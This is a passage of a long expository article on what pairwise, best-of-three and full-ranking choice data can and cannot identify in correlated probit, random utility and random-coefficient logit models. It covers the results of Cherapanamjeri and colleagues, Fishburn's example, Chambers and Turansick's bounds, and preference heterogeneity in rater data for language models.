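These distances don't determine the directions of the lines. Each of the three lines can rotate around the centre while staying the same distance from it, so three angles are free. Rotating the whole picture doesn't change a round cloud, which removes one free angle. The lines must also meet at a single point, which removes another. The remaining angle is the one number that pairwise answers leave undetermined for three options.

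### From angles to difference variances

Three-way answers determine the angles. The slice for 3, 2, 1 contains the people for whom both X_3 − X_2 and X_2 − X_1 are positive. We know from the pairwise answers how often each gap is positive. Given those frequencies, the probability that both are positive depends only on the correlation between the gaps and strictly increases with it. In the picture, a higher correlation means a wider slice. Each probability therefore corresponds to exactly one angle, which is 60° for the 1.6% in A and about 50° for the 0.7% in B.

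Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this by writing the probability of a wedge as an integral and differentiating it with respect to the wedge's angle. Statisticians have used the same relation since 1900, when Karl Pearson inferred the correlation between two normal variables from a two-by-two table of counts.

Applying the same step to a second slice gives a second angle. The third follows because opposite slices have equal angles and the six angles add up to 360 degrees.

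| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the order 3, 2, 1 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Probability of the order 3, 1, 2 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Angle of the slices with option 1 in the middle | 60° | 32° |
| Angle of the slices with option 2 in the middle | 60° | 50° |
| Angle of the slices with option 3 in the middle | 60° | 98° |

The three angles add up to 180° and are the angles of a triangle. The gap between options 1 and 3 is the sum of the gap between 1 and 2 and the gap between 2 and 3. We can draw each gap as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the correlation between the two gaps. The arrows then add up as the gaps do, so they form a triangle with the options at its corners and sides s_12, s_23 and s_13. The angle at each option's corner equals the angle of the slices that have that option in the middle.

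The angles of a triangle determine its shape. For model B, the sine rule gives sides s_23, s_13 and s_12 in the proportions 0.53, 0.76 and 0.99, which match the ratios of the standard deviations we started from (0.990, 1.414 and 1.838). Multiplying each s_ij by z_ij gives the mean gaps. This determines everything in the model except the zero and the unit, which cannot be identified from choices.

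The assumption that Σ has rank n − 1 ensures that the triangle has positive area. If the values of the two buses were perfectly correlated and had the same variance, both buses would be at the same corner, and the slices where the car ranks between them would have no width.

Three-way rankings contain slightly more information than the proof needs. The six ranking probabilities sum to one, so five are free, and the model has four unknowns. The extra one makes the model testable, because the mean gap between options 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two mean gaps. Rankings from a population that doesn't follow the correlated probit will usually violate this equality.

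### When all the means are equal

Three-way answers identify Σ most easily when the means are equal, which is the case where pairwise answers give no information about it. The three lines then cross at the centre of the cloud. Because the cloud is round, the fraction of the population in each slice equals the slice's share of the full circle. This picture follows from Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' argument, although they do not draw it.

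Let θ_k be the angle at option k's corner of the triangle, in radians. Each of the two rankings with k in the middle then has probability θ_k/2π. All pairwise probabilities are 1/2, so the subtraction rule gives

P(k is the best of three) = 1/2 − θ_k/2π.

In the bus example with variances of 1, the buses are √(2 − 2ρ) apart and each is √2 from the car. With ρ = 0, the triangle is equilateral and each option has a share of 1/3. With ρ = 0.8, the buses are 0.63 apart, the angle at the car's corner shrinks to about 26°, and the car's share rises to 0.428. The earlier arcsine formula for the car's share describes the same triangle.

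The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose that every pair splits evenly and that the best-of-three shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. The angles are then 18°, 72° and 90°, and the sides s_23, s_13 and s_12 are in the proportions 0.31, 0.95 and 1. Options 2 and 3 are therefore close substitutes, and option 1 is different from both. The even pairwise splits alone would not have revealed this.

### More than three options

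With more than three options, each set of three has its own triangle, but the answers give only the triangle's shape, not its size. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues bring the triangles to a common scale by matching their shared sides. For example, the triangles for options 1, 2 and 3 and for options 1, 2 and 4 both contain the side s_12, so we can rescale the second triangle until its s_12 matches that of the first.

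Doing this for every triple that contains options 1 and 2 gives the standard deviation of the gap between each other option and option 1, and of the gap between that option and option 2. For any other pair j and k, we then apply the same step to the triangle for options 1, j and k. We already know the length of its side s_1j, so we can find the length of s_jk. Four options are the corners of a tetrahedron, and more options are the corners of the corresponding shape in higher dimensions.

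The rest is bookkeeping. If we choose the unit so that the sum of s_ij² over all i and j equals 2n², the normalised covariance matrix is

Σ_ii = (1/n) Σ_j s_ij² − 1, and Σ_ij = (Σ_ii + Σ_jj − s_ij²)/2,

where the symbol Σ_j in the first formula is an ordinary sum over j. For the invented shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, this gives variances of 1.86, 0.64 and 0.50, and a correlation of 0.63 between options 2 and 3. The mean gaps z_ij s_ij, together with the convention that the means sum to zero, give μ.

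The triples that contain option 1 are enough for this argument, which for ten options is 36 out of 120. If all the means differ, the triples that contain both options 1 and 2 are enough. They put all the means on a common scale, and pairwise answers then give every remaining s_ij as (μ_i − μ_j)/z_ij. Ten options then require all 45 pairs but only eight triples, one for each of the n − 2 numbers that pairwise answers leave undetermined. With real data, this shortcut fails for near-ties because it divides one number close to zero by another. It also doesn't determine how many answers each question needs, which requires further theorems about sample size.

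### Best-of-three choices without pairs

According to the paper's abstract, "best-of-three preference data" solves the problem. Emma Frejinger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, said in MIT News that simply asking users for their best-of-three choices makes it possible to train these models accurately. But the proof uses ranking probabilities, and calculating them by subtraction requires pairwise probabilities as well as best-of-three probabilities.

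With only three options, best-of-three choices can't identify the model by themselves. The three shares sum to one, so they provide only two independent numbers, and the model has four unknowns. Suppose two buses and a car each get a share of 1/3. Their values could be uncorrelated, with equal means and variances. In a second population with the same shares, the buses' values could have a correlation of 0.8 and the car's mean could be about 0.35 lower than theirs. The lower mean reduces the car's share, but the buses split their supporters, and the two effects cancel. Pairwise questions distinguish the populations, because the car beats each bus half the time in the first and 40% of the time in the second.

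With four or more options, counting no longer rules out identification from best-of-three choices alone, but the theorem doesn't establish it either. Four options have four triples, which provide eight numbers for eight unknowns, and five options have ten triples, which provide 20 numbers for 13 unknowns. A safe design collects both pairwise and best-of-three choices, or asks people to rank each triple by naming the best and second-best options.

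Combining the two kinds of answer by subtraction assumes that people value coffee and tea the same way whether or not milk is an option, so a context effect would make the subtraction invalid. The proof also depends on the normal distribution, because it assumes that the shape of the cloud is already known when it converts the probability of a slice into an angle.

### Earlier results on the same model

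Transport researchers had studied the identification of this model, which they call the multinomial probit, for decades before Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who write that "even *identifiability* results" did not exist before their own work. The transport researchers used different data, and much of what they established was also different.

Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, considered people who each choose once from the same J options, such as ways of getting to work. Only differences in value affect the choice, so he counted J − 1 means and J(J − 1)/2 variances and covariances of those differences, minus one because the unit of value is arbitrary. For three options, this gives four parameters, the same number as in the triangle argument.

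Bunch also warned that a model can have the right number of free parameters and still not be identified. One such model, almost identical to the bus example, fixes the variances of options 1 and 2 at 1, lets them be correlated, and gives option 3 its own variance and no correlation with either. He found it in a 1979 book by Daganzo and in a later simulation study. He credits Dansie (1985), in *Parameter estimability in the multinomial probit model*, with pointing out that choices cannot identify it.

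The triangle makes the reason easy to see. Options 1 and 2 are equally far from option 3, so the triangle has two equal sides and a single number describes its shape. The specification tries to get two numbers out of it, the correlation between the buses and the variance of the car. With equal means, all three of these populations produce the same probability for every possible ranking:

| Correlation between the buses | Variance of each bus | Variance of the car |
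|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |

In every row, the car gets 42.8% of the best-of-three choices. From this share, a researcher can infer that opinions about the gap between the buses vary much less than opinions about the gap between either bus and the car. Opinions of the two buses may be strongly correlated, or people may disagree far more about the car than about the buses.

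This limits what it can mean to recover correlations from choices. *What can we learn about correlations from multinomial probit estimates?* (Monfardini and Santos Silva, 2006) proves more generally that if all options have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, no choice data can distinguish that correlation from zero. In both cases all the difference variances are equal and, with three options, the triangle is equilateral.

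They also show that some correlation must exist if one of the triangle's angles is 90° or more. Uncorrelated values always produce a triangle with all three angles below 90°, whatever their variances. Model B has an angle of 98°, so it must contain some correlation. The bus example with ρ = 0.8 has no angle above about 77°, so uncorrelated values could produce the same triangle. When the means are equal, at least two of the values must be correlated if any option's best-of-three share is 25% or less.

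None of this affects predictions about the same options, because forecasting someone's next choice and comparing two menus both depend only on the differences between values.

The transport researchers' data also included measured attributes, such as prices, that vary from person to person. Without them, if everyone chooses once from the same full list, the data consist of only J − 1 free shares, far too few to identify the covariances. Monfardini and Santos Silva cite Michael Keane's (1992) result that, even with such attributes, identification is tenuous unless some of them affect the value of only one option.

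Bunch took the means and covariances of the differences as the observable quantities and asked which specifications they could support. He did not prove that choice probabilities determine those means and covariances. The theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues adds to his work by identifying the full model without attributes, from variation in which options people see. Their claim to be first is plausible for that kind of data but too broad as they phrase it. Their appendix is also too broad in saying that existing methods for fitting probits with up to a hundred options "cannot actually recover the correlations properly". Their impossibility theorem supports this only if the data are pairwise and the options have no measured attributes.

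### Predicting the choices of new people

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the additional information helps in practice. In the tests that predict a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others, they fitted each model to 90% of the people in a dataset and tested it on the other 10%.

The fitted probit makes a prediction by drawing many random sets of values and keeping those that reproduce the ranking of the four known items. It then predicts whichever of the other two items has the higher value more often in the remaining sets. The logit always predicts the more popular of the two.

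The paper also includes two methods that use linked answers. Matrix completion, a standard technique in recommender systems, estimates each training user's score for every item, then counts how often users with the given ranking prefer one item to the other. The "direct" method does the same count on the raw training data.

On synthetic data generated from a correlated probit, the three-way answers clearly helped, most of all when the means were equal and the covariances were plus or minus one. The best-of-three probit scored 79% in that set-up, which is probably as high as any method could score. The paper's plotted examples have eight options, and if these split into two opposed groups of four, a random pair comes from different groups 57% of the time. A model that correctly identifies which group a person prefers will predict all of these pairs correctly and half of the others, for an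 accuracy of 79%.

Matrix completion scored within one percentage point of the best-of-three probit in all eight synthetic set-ups, even though the probit did not use information about which triples came from the same person. If the probit's assumptions hold, three-way answers that aren't linked to individuals can replace a long record of each person's answers.

On real data there was much less to gain. These are median accuracies for seven of the 16 combinations of dataset and settings, all of them with items identified by label only:

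| Dataset | Logit | Probit, best-of-three | Matrix completion | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked every dish | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sushi, people ranked only some dishes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MovieLens, films with over 1,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MovieLens, films with over 50,000 ratings | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
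| Netflix, films with over 10,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Netflix, films with over 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Over all 16 combinations, the best-of-three probit beat the logit once, by two points on the fully ranked sushi data. It lost once, by one point on MovieLens, and tied to two decimal places in the other 14. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over the logit "modest", which overstates it. The improvement they emphasise, over the pairwise probit, is real, but the pairwise probit was worse than the logit in every combination. Much of the gain from three-way answers came from correcting errors caused by fitting correlations to pairwise data, which could not identify them.

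The gain may be small because the correlations in these datasets are of little use for this particular task. On the fully ranked sushi data, counting directly among people who had ranked everything also reached only 68%, so the probit seems to have extracted most of what four known rankings reveal about the next choice. On the jokes, the direct method gained just one point over the logit. The comparison is less informative where people rated only some of the items. The direct method does badly there because few training users have ranked the right combination, and its 50% on the partly ranked sushi data is no better than guessing.

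### What accuracy can show about the correlations

An accuracy score counts only whether the model picked the right item, so accounting for a correlation affects the score only when it changes the predicted winner. Suppose the means alone give one film a 70% chance of beating another, and a person's earlier rankings raise that to 90%. The logit and a perfect correlated model pick the same film and get the same score. A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the average log-likelihood of the held-out choices, would distinguish the two models.

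The correlated probit could therefore tie with the logit whether its estimated correlations are strong and correct or mostly noise. The researchers could compare the estimated covariance matrix with the true one on the synthetic data, but they couldn't do this for sushi or films. For those datasets, accuracy can show at most that using the estimated correlations together improves predictions, as it clearly did in one dataset. It can't confirm the correlation between any particular pair of items.

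The fitted correlations offer another check, and many of the strongest ones in the Netflix data look sensible. The correlation is 0.56 between the first two *Spider-Man* films, 0.57 between the two volumes of *Kill Bill*, 0.65 between *Finding Nemo* and *Shrek*, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. The data used to fit the model included no information about genres or sequels, so these patterns must come from the ratings.

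The MovieLens list is much harder to interpret. Its strongest positive correlations include *Father of the Bride Part II* with the James Bond film *GoldenEye* (0.61) and *City Slickers II* with *Little Women* (0.59). Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do not comment on these pairs. The most extreme of thousands of estimates tend to be the ones with the largest errors, so the list may reflect sampling noise more than taste.

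Film ratings pose a further problem because people choose which films to watch and rate. Only people who rated all three films in a triple contribute data on it, and someone who disliked the first *Spider-Man* probably skipped the second. Each triple therefore describes a different part of the population, whereas the theorem requires the same μ and Σ for every triple. The fully ranked sushi data avoid this problem because every respondent ranked every dish, which may help explain why the probit's one clear gain came from those data.

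The sushi model also gives the best evidence that correlations matter for decisions, because including them changed the recommended two-dish menu even though it added only two points of accuracy. The paper names the probit's dishes as uni (sea urchin) and maguro, but it translates maguro there as "fatty tuna", which is its translation of toro everywhere else. The probit may therefore have kept toro, the best single dish, and added sea urchin. Under either reading, it replaced one of the logit's two kinds of tuna with sea urchin, the dish that people disagreed about most.

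## What larger choice sets cannot reveal without a distributional assumption

Three-way answers identify the correlated probit only because its values are assumed to be normally distributed. Without that assumption, a random utility model is just a list of probabilities, one for each ranking, that add up to one.

With three options, the five numbers from pairs and best-of-three choices still determine the whole list, as in the drinks example. With four options there are 24 rankings, so 23 free probabilities, and choices no longer supply enough numbers:

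| Sets shown | Number of sets | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 6 |
| Triples | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 17 |

A researcher who asks "which of these is best?" about every possible set, with unlimited respondents, is still six numbers short.

### Fishburn's example

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998, and Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, retell it. It compares two populations, labelled here "matched" and "crossed":

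| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Crossed | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

Everyone in both populations prefers a and b to c and d. If a set contains both a and b, each gets half the choices. If it contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. The only other set is c and d, and each gets half the choices. Every choice probability across all 11 sets is therefore the same in the two populations. Three-way rankings can't distinguish the populations either, because pairwise and best-of-three probabilities determine the ranking probabilities.

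Yet the people who prefer a to b all prefer c to d in the matched population, and all prefer d to c in the crossed one. A forecaster who knows that someone prefers a to b, and uses this to predict their choice between c and d, could be right every time or wrong every time, and no choice data would show which. The difference matters less to someone choosing a menu, because a menu of a and b contains everybody's favourite in both populations.

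### Where the information goes missing

Falmagne's 1978 theorem shows what the choice probabilities do contain. For any option, they determine how likely it is that a particular group of options ranks above it and all the others rank below. For example, the probability that a and b come first, in either order, and c comes third is

P(c from {c, d}) − P(c from {a, c, d}) − P(c from {b, c, d}) + P(c from {a, b, c, d}).

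In Fishburn's populations this is 1/2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1/2. These are the Block-Marschak sums from the drinks example. They contain the same information as the choice probabilities, because either set can be calculated from the other.

Chambers and Turansick draw the sums as a network whose nodes are sets of options. Each person starts at the full set and moves to a smaller one by removing their favourite, then their next favourite, until nothing remains. A ranking is a complete path through the network, and each of Falmagne's sums gives the share of people who take a particular step. In both of Fishburn's populations, half the people reach {c, d} by removing a and then b, and the other half by removing b and then a. From there, half remove c next and half remove d. The sums don't show how the order in which people remove a and b is related to the order in which they remove c and d.

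Even data from every choice set can fail to identify how the order of the top-ranked options is related to the order of the rest. This requires at least two options in each group, so it can't happen with three options. Four options can be split into a top pair and a bottom pair in six ways. For each split, the data don't identify the one number that describes how the order of the top pair is related to the order of the bottom pair, which leaves six numbers missing in total.

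*Attention Overload* (2021) models respondents who overlook some of the options. Even after the model recovers what they would choose with full attention, the distribution over rankings may still be undetermined.

Fishburn's populations are extreme because nobody in them prefers c to a. For a milder case, suppose that choices from every subset of the four options split evenly, as they would if all 24 rankings were equally common. How many of the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d?

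- A sixth of the population puts a and c in the top two places, and all of them have both preferences.
- Another sixth puts a and b in the top two places. Anywhere from none to half of these people have both preferences.
- The same goes for the sixth who put c and d in the top two places.

Nobody else prefers both a to b and c to d, so the people who do make up between 1/6 and 1/3 of the population. Since half the population prefers a to b, between 1/3 and 2/3 of that half also prefer c to d.

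### Why the probit gives an answer anyway

A correlated probit fitted to these evenly split choices puts the figure at exactly one half. It gets there through an identity that expresses the covariance of two separate gaps in terms of four difference variances:

Cov(X_a − X_b, X_c − X_d) = (s_ad² + s_bc² − s_ac² − s_bd²)/2.

If every set splits evenly, the fitted difference variances are all equal and the covariance is zero.

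The identity is algebra and holds for any values with finite variances. Normality matters because it lets the researcher work out the four difference variances from choices. Fishburn's example shows what happens without it if each person's options are worth four, three, two and one points, from favourite to least favourite. In the matched population, a is always two points ahead of c, and b is always two points ahead of d, so those gaps have no variance. The lead of a over d, like the lead of b over c, is three points for half the people and one point for the rest. Each of these leads has a variance of 1, so the identity gives a covariance of 1. In the crossed population, the constant and varying gaps are swapped, and the covariance is −1. But everyone chooses a over c in both populations, so the researcher can't tell from their choices whether a's lead is constant.

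If the gap between a and c is normally distributed with some variance, some people will prefer c to a, however large a's average lead. The model uses their frequency, along with the other pairwise and three-way answers, to calculate s_ac. If a and b are far more popular than c and d, the estimated correlation depends on a small minority with unusual preferences and on the assumption that the tails of the distribution are normal. The theorem about three-way answers is correct, but the conclusion about two pairs with no option in common depends partly on the data and partly on the functional form.

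Choice data can partly test the functional form. With four options, the probit has eight unknowns and choices supply 17 numbers, which leaves nine equalities to check. Failing any of them would show that the model is wrong, but passing all nine would not confirm the correlation. The evenly split choices pass every one, and the true correlation could still be a third or two thirds.

A direct test needs both comparisons from the same person. The researcher could fit the probit to pairwise and best-of-three answers, use it to predict the share of people who have both preferences (a over b and c over d) or neither, and then ask a fresh sample to rank all four options. In the evenly split case, the probit predicts a share of 50%, and the possible range is 33% to 67%. Two hundred rankings would estimate the share with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large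 error in the prediction.

### Ruling out rankings in advance

Another way to make the answer unique is to assume that some rankings never occur. Chambers and Turansick prove that if choices from all possible sets always determine how common each permitted ranking is, then there are at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 permitted rankings, where n is the number of options.

For four options this is 18, one more than the 17 free numbers that choices supply. The extra one is there because the shares of the permitted rankings must add up to 100%. The limit grows much more slowly than the number of possible rankings:

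| Options | Possible rankings | Longest identified list | Minimum share ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 25% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 58% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 99.5% |

Chambers and Turansick conclude that assumptions of this kind "must assume away almost all types of behavior". The mild-sounding assumption that no two people have exactly opposite rankings is not enough. With five options, it still permits lists of up to 60 rankings, ten more than the limit. Keeping the list short isn't necessarily enough either, since Fishburn's example needs only four rankings.

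The bound doesn't apply to the correlated probit, which permits every ranking but restricts their probabilities. With four options, the model's eight parameters determine all 23 free ranking probabilities.

**Single-crossing preferences** are a much stronger restriction, which Chambers and Turansick take from Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017). Suppose hotels differ in price and comfort, and guests differ only in how much they will pay for comfort. If we line the guests up from least to most willing to pay, then for any two hotels, preferences switch at most once along the line, from the cheaper to the more comfortable. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives an example from lottery experiments, where the rankings have this property if people differ only in a single measure of risk aversion.

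A single-crossing list has at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is seven for four options and 46 for ten. With this restriction, pairwise comparisons identify the full distribution of rankings, provided the researcher knows which option in each pair appeals to which end of the line. If 30% of guests choose the cheaper hotel in one pair and 50% do so in another, these are the first 30% and the first 50% of the same line, so everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one.

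In Fishburn's example, the population a researcher recovers under this restriction depends on how they assume people are ordered along the line. Placing the people drawn to a at the same end as those drawn to c yields the matched population, while placing them with those drawn to d yields the crossed one. Both fit the data perfectly. The restriction also excludes two independent tastes. If guests differ in their budgets and also in whether they like the sea or the mountains, all four combinations of preferences over two pairs of hotels can occur, but a line allows only three.

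Chambers and Turansick propose a looser condition, **edge decomposability**. On the railway map, it requires that in every selection of rankings from the list, at least one has a section of track to itself. The researcher reads off that ranking's share, subtracts it, and repeats the process with the rankings that remain. Take the list abcd, badc, abdc. Only badc starts with b, so its share is the share of people who choose b from all four alternatives. Only abcd puts c above d, so its share is the share of people who choose c over d when offered just those two. The remaining people must rank abdc.

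Adding bacd to the list brings back Fishburn's problem. The three-ranking list worked because we assumed that nobody who likes b best prefers c to d, and choice data can't support that assumption. The longest lists that meet the condition reach the limit. With four options, a researcher can keep 18 of the 24 rankings by dropping one for each of the six ways to split the options into a top two and a bottom two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chambers and Turansick give eight rankings of eight options in which no ranking is the only one to place a particular option directly below a particular set of options, but solving simultaneous equations still recovers all the shares.

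Their condition also covers the rotations of a single order, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Each option comes first in exactly one of these rankings, so the share of people who choose it from all four options equals the share who hold that ranking. Such a population can produce the majority cycles that the correlated probit rules out, but it must contain nobody with any of the other 20 rankings.

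When the options are lotteries, their structure can replace a list. Chambers and Turansick note that choices identify the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that under broader theories of risk preference, the distribution can again fail to be unique, even when everyone prefers lotteries with better chances of good outcomes.

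A researcher could instead accept that several distributions fit and choose one by convention. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes a proposal by Suleymanov (2024) that always selects exactly one distribution, called branching-independent. At each station on the map, this distribution treats how people arrived as independent of how they leave. In Fishburn's example, it gives each of the four rankings a probability of 1/4. Such a distribution exists for any choice probabilities that a random utility model can produce, so choice data cannot provide evidence for or against the independence it assumes.

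### Predicting choices from larger sets

Surveys usually show people a few options at a time, but researchers often want to know what people would choose from a longer list. Choices from pairs and triples are enough to determine this under the correlated probit, but they may not be if the distribution over rankings can take any form.

Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Discrete Choice, Permutations, and Reconstruction*, give a series of examples, the simplest with four options. In one population, everyone ranks a or b first and the other last, with c and d in between in either order. In the other, c and d come first and last, in either order, and a and b come in between, also in either order. If all the permitted orders are equally common, people split evenly on every pair in both populations. But everyone's favourite is a or b in the first population and c or d in the second.

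Best-of-three choices reveal the difference here, but not in a larger example. Take four red options and four blue ones, and suppose everyone's ranking, from best to worst, follows the colour pattern red, blue, blue, red, blue, red, red, blue, with the order within each colour random. A second population has the colours swapped. Both populations have the same probabilities for every choice from two or three options, and even for every three-way ranking. Yet the favourite of all eight is always red in the first population and always blue in the second. No correlated probit fits these three-way answers, so a researcher with enough of them would at least notice that the model was wrong.

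Chierichetti and colleagues also prove an error bound for a simple method. It predicts choices from K options by averaging each option's share over all sets of size k, counting zero where the option is absent. The predicted shares misplace at most a fraction 1 − k/K of the choices. In the drinks example, averaging the three pairs gives coffee, tea and milk 30%, 40% and 30%, against true shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. That misplaces 10% of the choices, while the bound is 33%. For predicting choices from ten options using triples, the bound is 70%, which rules out very little. The method does worst when everyone has the same ranking, even though pairwise answers would then reveal that ranking exactly.

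Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* that predicting choices from large sets well requires data on small sets whose size grows with the square root of the number of options, n. Choices from small sets show how often an option beats every member of various small groups. A suitable weighted sum of these probabilities approximates the probability that the option beats every other member of a large set, which makes it the best of that set. For an error of at most ε, the small sets must go up to a constant times √(n ln(1/ε)).

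If the sets stay well below √n, no method can give such a guarantee. The paper constructs two populations whose choices match on all the small sets, although a particular option is almost everyone's favourite in one and almost nobody's in the other. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so a survey designer can't use it to decide how many options to show from a list of 50. It is also a worst-case result. Real tastes may be much easier to predict, but showing that requires an assumption about them or data on larger sets.

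The same paper gives an example that bears on whether to collect best-of-three choices without pairs. Suppose three of ten options are special. Each person ranks one of them first, chosen at random, then the seven ordinary options in random order, and the other two special ones last. Best-of-three choices split evenly in every triple, as they would if all rankings were equally common. But each special option is the favourite of a third of the population, and the ordinary ones are nobody's favourite. Pairwise choices reveal the difference, because a special option beats an ordinary one only a third of the time instead of half.

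Some other quantities can be identified in principle but are hard to determine in practice. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins prove that reconstructing all choice probabilities for n options exactly requires observing on the order of 2^n sets. Their proof uses populations whose choices split evenly in every set but one. With 20 options and an exceptional set of ten, the departure from an even split is about four parts in a billion, so missing it would matter little. Their result about ranks is a more serious problem. Full choice data determine how often an option comes first, second, third and so on. But two populations ranking ten options can have almost the same choice data even though one always puts a certain option in an odd place and the other always puts it in an even place. The data differ only in that 1 person in 256 in the first population picks that option from the full set, and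 nobody in the second does.

A researcher can also fit a distribution over rankings directly, without assuming a functional form. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) does this with a linear programming algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the number of options grows, provided the choice sets have a fixed size. The algorithm finds a distribution whose average fit is close to the best possible. But many other distributions may fit equally well, so the one it returns is not reliable evidence about correlations.

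### What full rankings add

Full rankings of four options show how each person orders both the top two and the bottom two, so they distinguish Fishburn's populations. Four-way rankings also show how any two pairwise preferences in a longer list are correlated, since two pairs involve at most four options.

Rankings of four options at a time do not identify the whole distribution over longer rankings. Five options have 119 free ranking probabilities, while the five possible sets of four supply at most 5 × 23 = 115 numbers. Full rankings of all the options do identify the distribution, but ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, most of which would never appear in a survey of a few thousand people. This hardly matters for most purposes, such as estimating the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d. That share is a single percentage, which a survey of that size estimates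 well. Two linked pairwise answers from each person would also be enough to estimate it.

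## Populations made up of people with different tastes

Fishburn's example gives no reason why the people who prefer a to b should also prefer c to d, but in practice there often is one. A reader who picks the longer of two news summaries will probably pick the longer of two others, because a liking for detail affects both choices. If researchers can measure features such as length, they can replace the distribution over rankings with a distribution over how much people care about each feature.

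The usual model of this kind is the **random-coefficient logit**, also called the mixed logit. Each option i has a list of measured features x_i, and each person has a list of weights β, one for each feature. The person's value for the option is β·x_i (each feature times its weight, added up) plus independent Gumbel noise. For a given β the choices follow an ordinary logit, so the population's choice probabilities are averages of logits:

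P(i chosen from S) = average over β of e^(β·x_i) / (sum of e^(β·x_j) over all j in S).

In this model, the population violates IIA even though each person obeys it. Options with similar features have correlated values, so they compete mostly with each other, as in McFadden's example of the bicycles and the pony. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009) counts hundreds of empirical studies that build on the model. Most of them assumed a shape for the distribution of β, often the normal. The question is whether choices identify the distribution without such an assumption.

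### Opposite tastes cancel out

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies people who rate the answers of language models, and shows that one pairwise comparison per person is not enough to identify how their preferences differ. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has weights −β, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the logistic curve. If someone in the first half chooses i over j with probability σ(z), someone in the second half does so with probability σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The average is 1/2 for every pair and every β. A population split between opposite preferences therefore produces the same choice frequencies as an indifferent one, as it did under the correlated probit with equal means.

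The problem also arises with uneven splits. The logistic curve is 1/2 plus an odd function, one that changes sign when z does. Each person with weights −β therefore cancels one person with weights β, and pairwise answers depend only on the surplus of one group over the other.

Three summaries of an article differ in length, coded as −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long. In one population, 60% of people have a weight of 2 on length and 40% have a weight of −2. In the other, 20% have a weight of 2 and 80% do not care about length.

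| | 60% want long, 40% want short | 20% want long, 80% don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Long beats medium | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Medium beats short | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Long beats short | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Best of three: long | 0.526 | 0.440 |
| Best of three: medium | 0.117 | 0.290 |
| Best of three: short | 0.356 | 0.270 |

Both populations have a 20% surplus of people who want long summaries. Pairwise answers show this surplus, but not whether the other 80% are indifferent, mildly divided or strongly divided. Adding summaries of other lengths would not help if people still compared only two at a time.

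Any density f(β) is the sum of an even part, (f(β) + f(−β))/2, and an odd part, (f(β) − f(−β))/2. Anonymous pairwise answers depend only on the odd part. Bajari and colleagues find the same limit using moments, which are averages of powers and products of the weights. With two options, they can recover the odd moments, such as the average of β and of β³, but not the even ones. Pairs therefore identify the average weight, which is 0.4 in both of the populations above, but not the variance, which produces the correlations and is 3.84 in one population and 0.64 in the other.

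This also explains why pairs could identify the correlations earlier, when the weights were jointly normal and not all their averages were zero. The normal shape links the even part to the odd part. For example, if a normal weight β has mean m and variance v, the average of β³ is m³ + 3mv, so we can solve for v from that average and m unless m is zero.

Bajari and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the weights on different features are independent. The average of β₁β₂² is an odd moment, and under independence, dividing it by the average of β₁ gives the average of β₂². This division is impossible if the average of β₁ is zero, and if all the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, half the population still chooses each option in every pair. Assuming independence also rules out the correlations between tastes that we want to study.

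### What a known sign adds

In *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, Gautier and Kitamura (2009) find the same limit without assuming logistic noise. In their model, a person says yes if a weighted sum of features is positive, and the noise is one more random weight. The unit of value is arbitrary, so they rescale each person's weights to a point on a sphere. A question divides the sphere into two halves, and the probability of a yes is the share of the population in one half. Two people at opposite points always answer differently, so again only the odd part of the density affects these probabilities.

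One way to recover the density, which goes back to Ichimura and Thompson (1998), is to assume that the whole population lies within one half of the sphere. Wherever the density is positive, it is then zero at the opposite point, so the density is twice its odd part where the odd part is positive, and zero elsewhere. The researcher doesn't need to know which half, but in practice the assumption usually comes from knowing the sign of one weight, such as the weight on price.

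Charging readers for their summaries helps in two ways. First, the exact opposite of someone who likes length and dislikes paying is someone who likes brevity and enjoys paying, so if nobody enjoys paying, the people who like length no longer have exact opposites. Second, the researcher can vary the price. A small surcharge on the long summary will change many choices if readers hardly care about length, but few if they are strongly divided.

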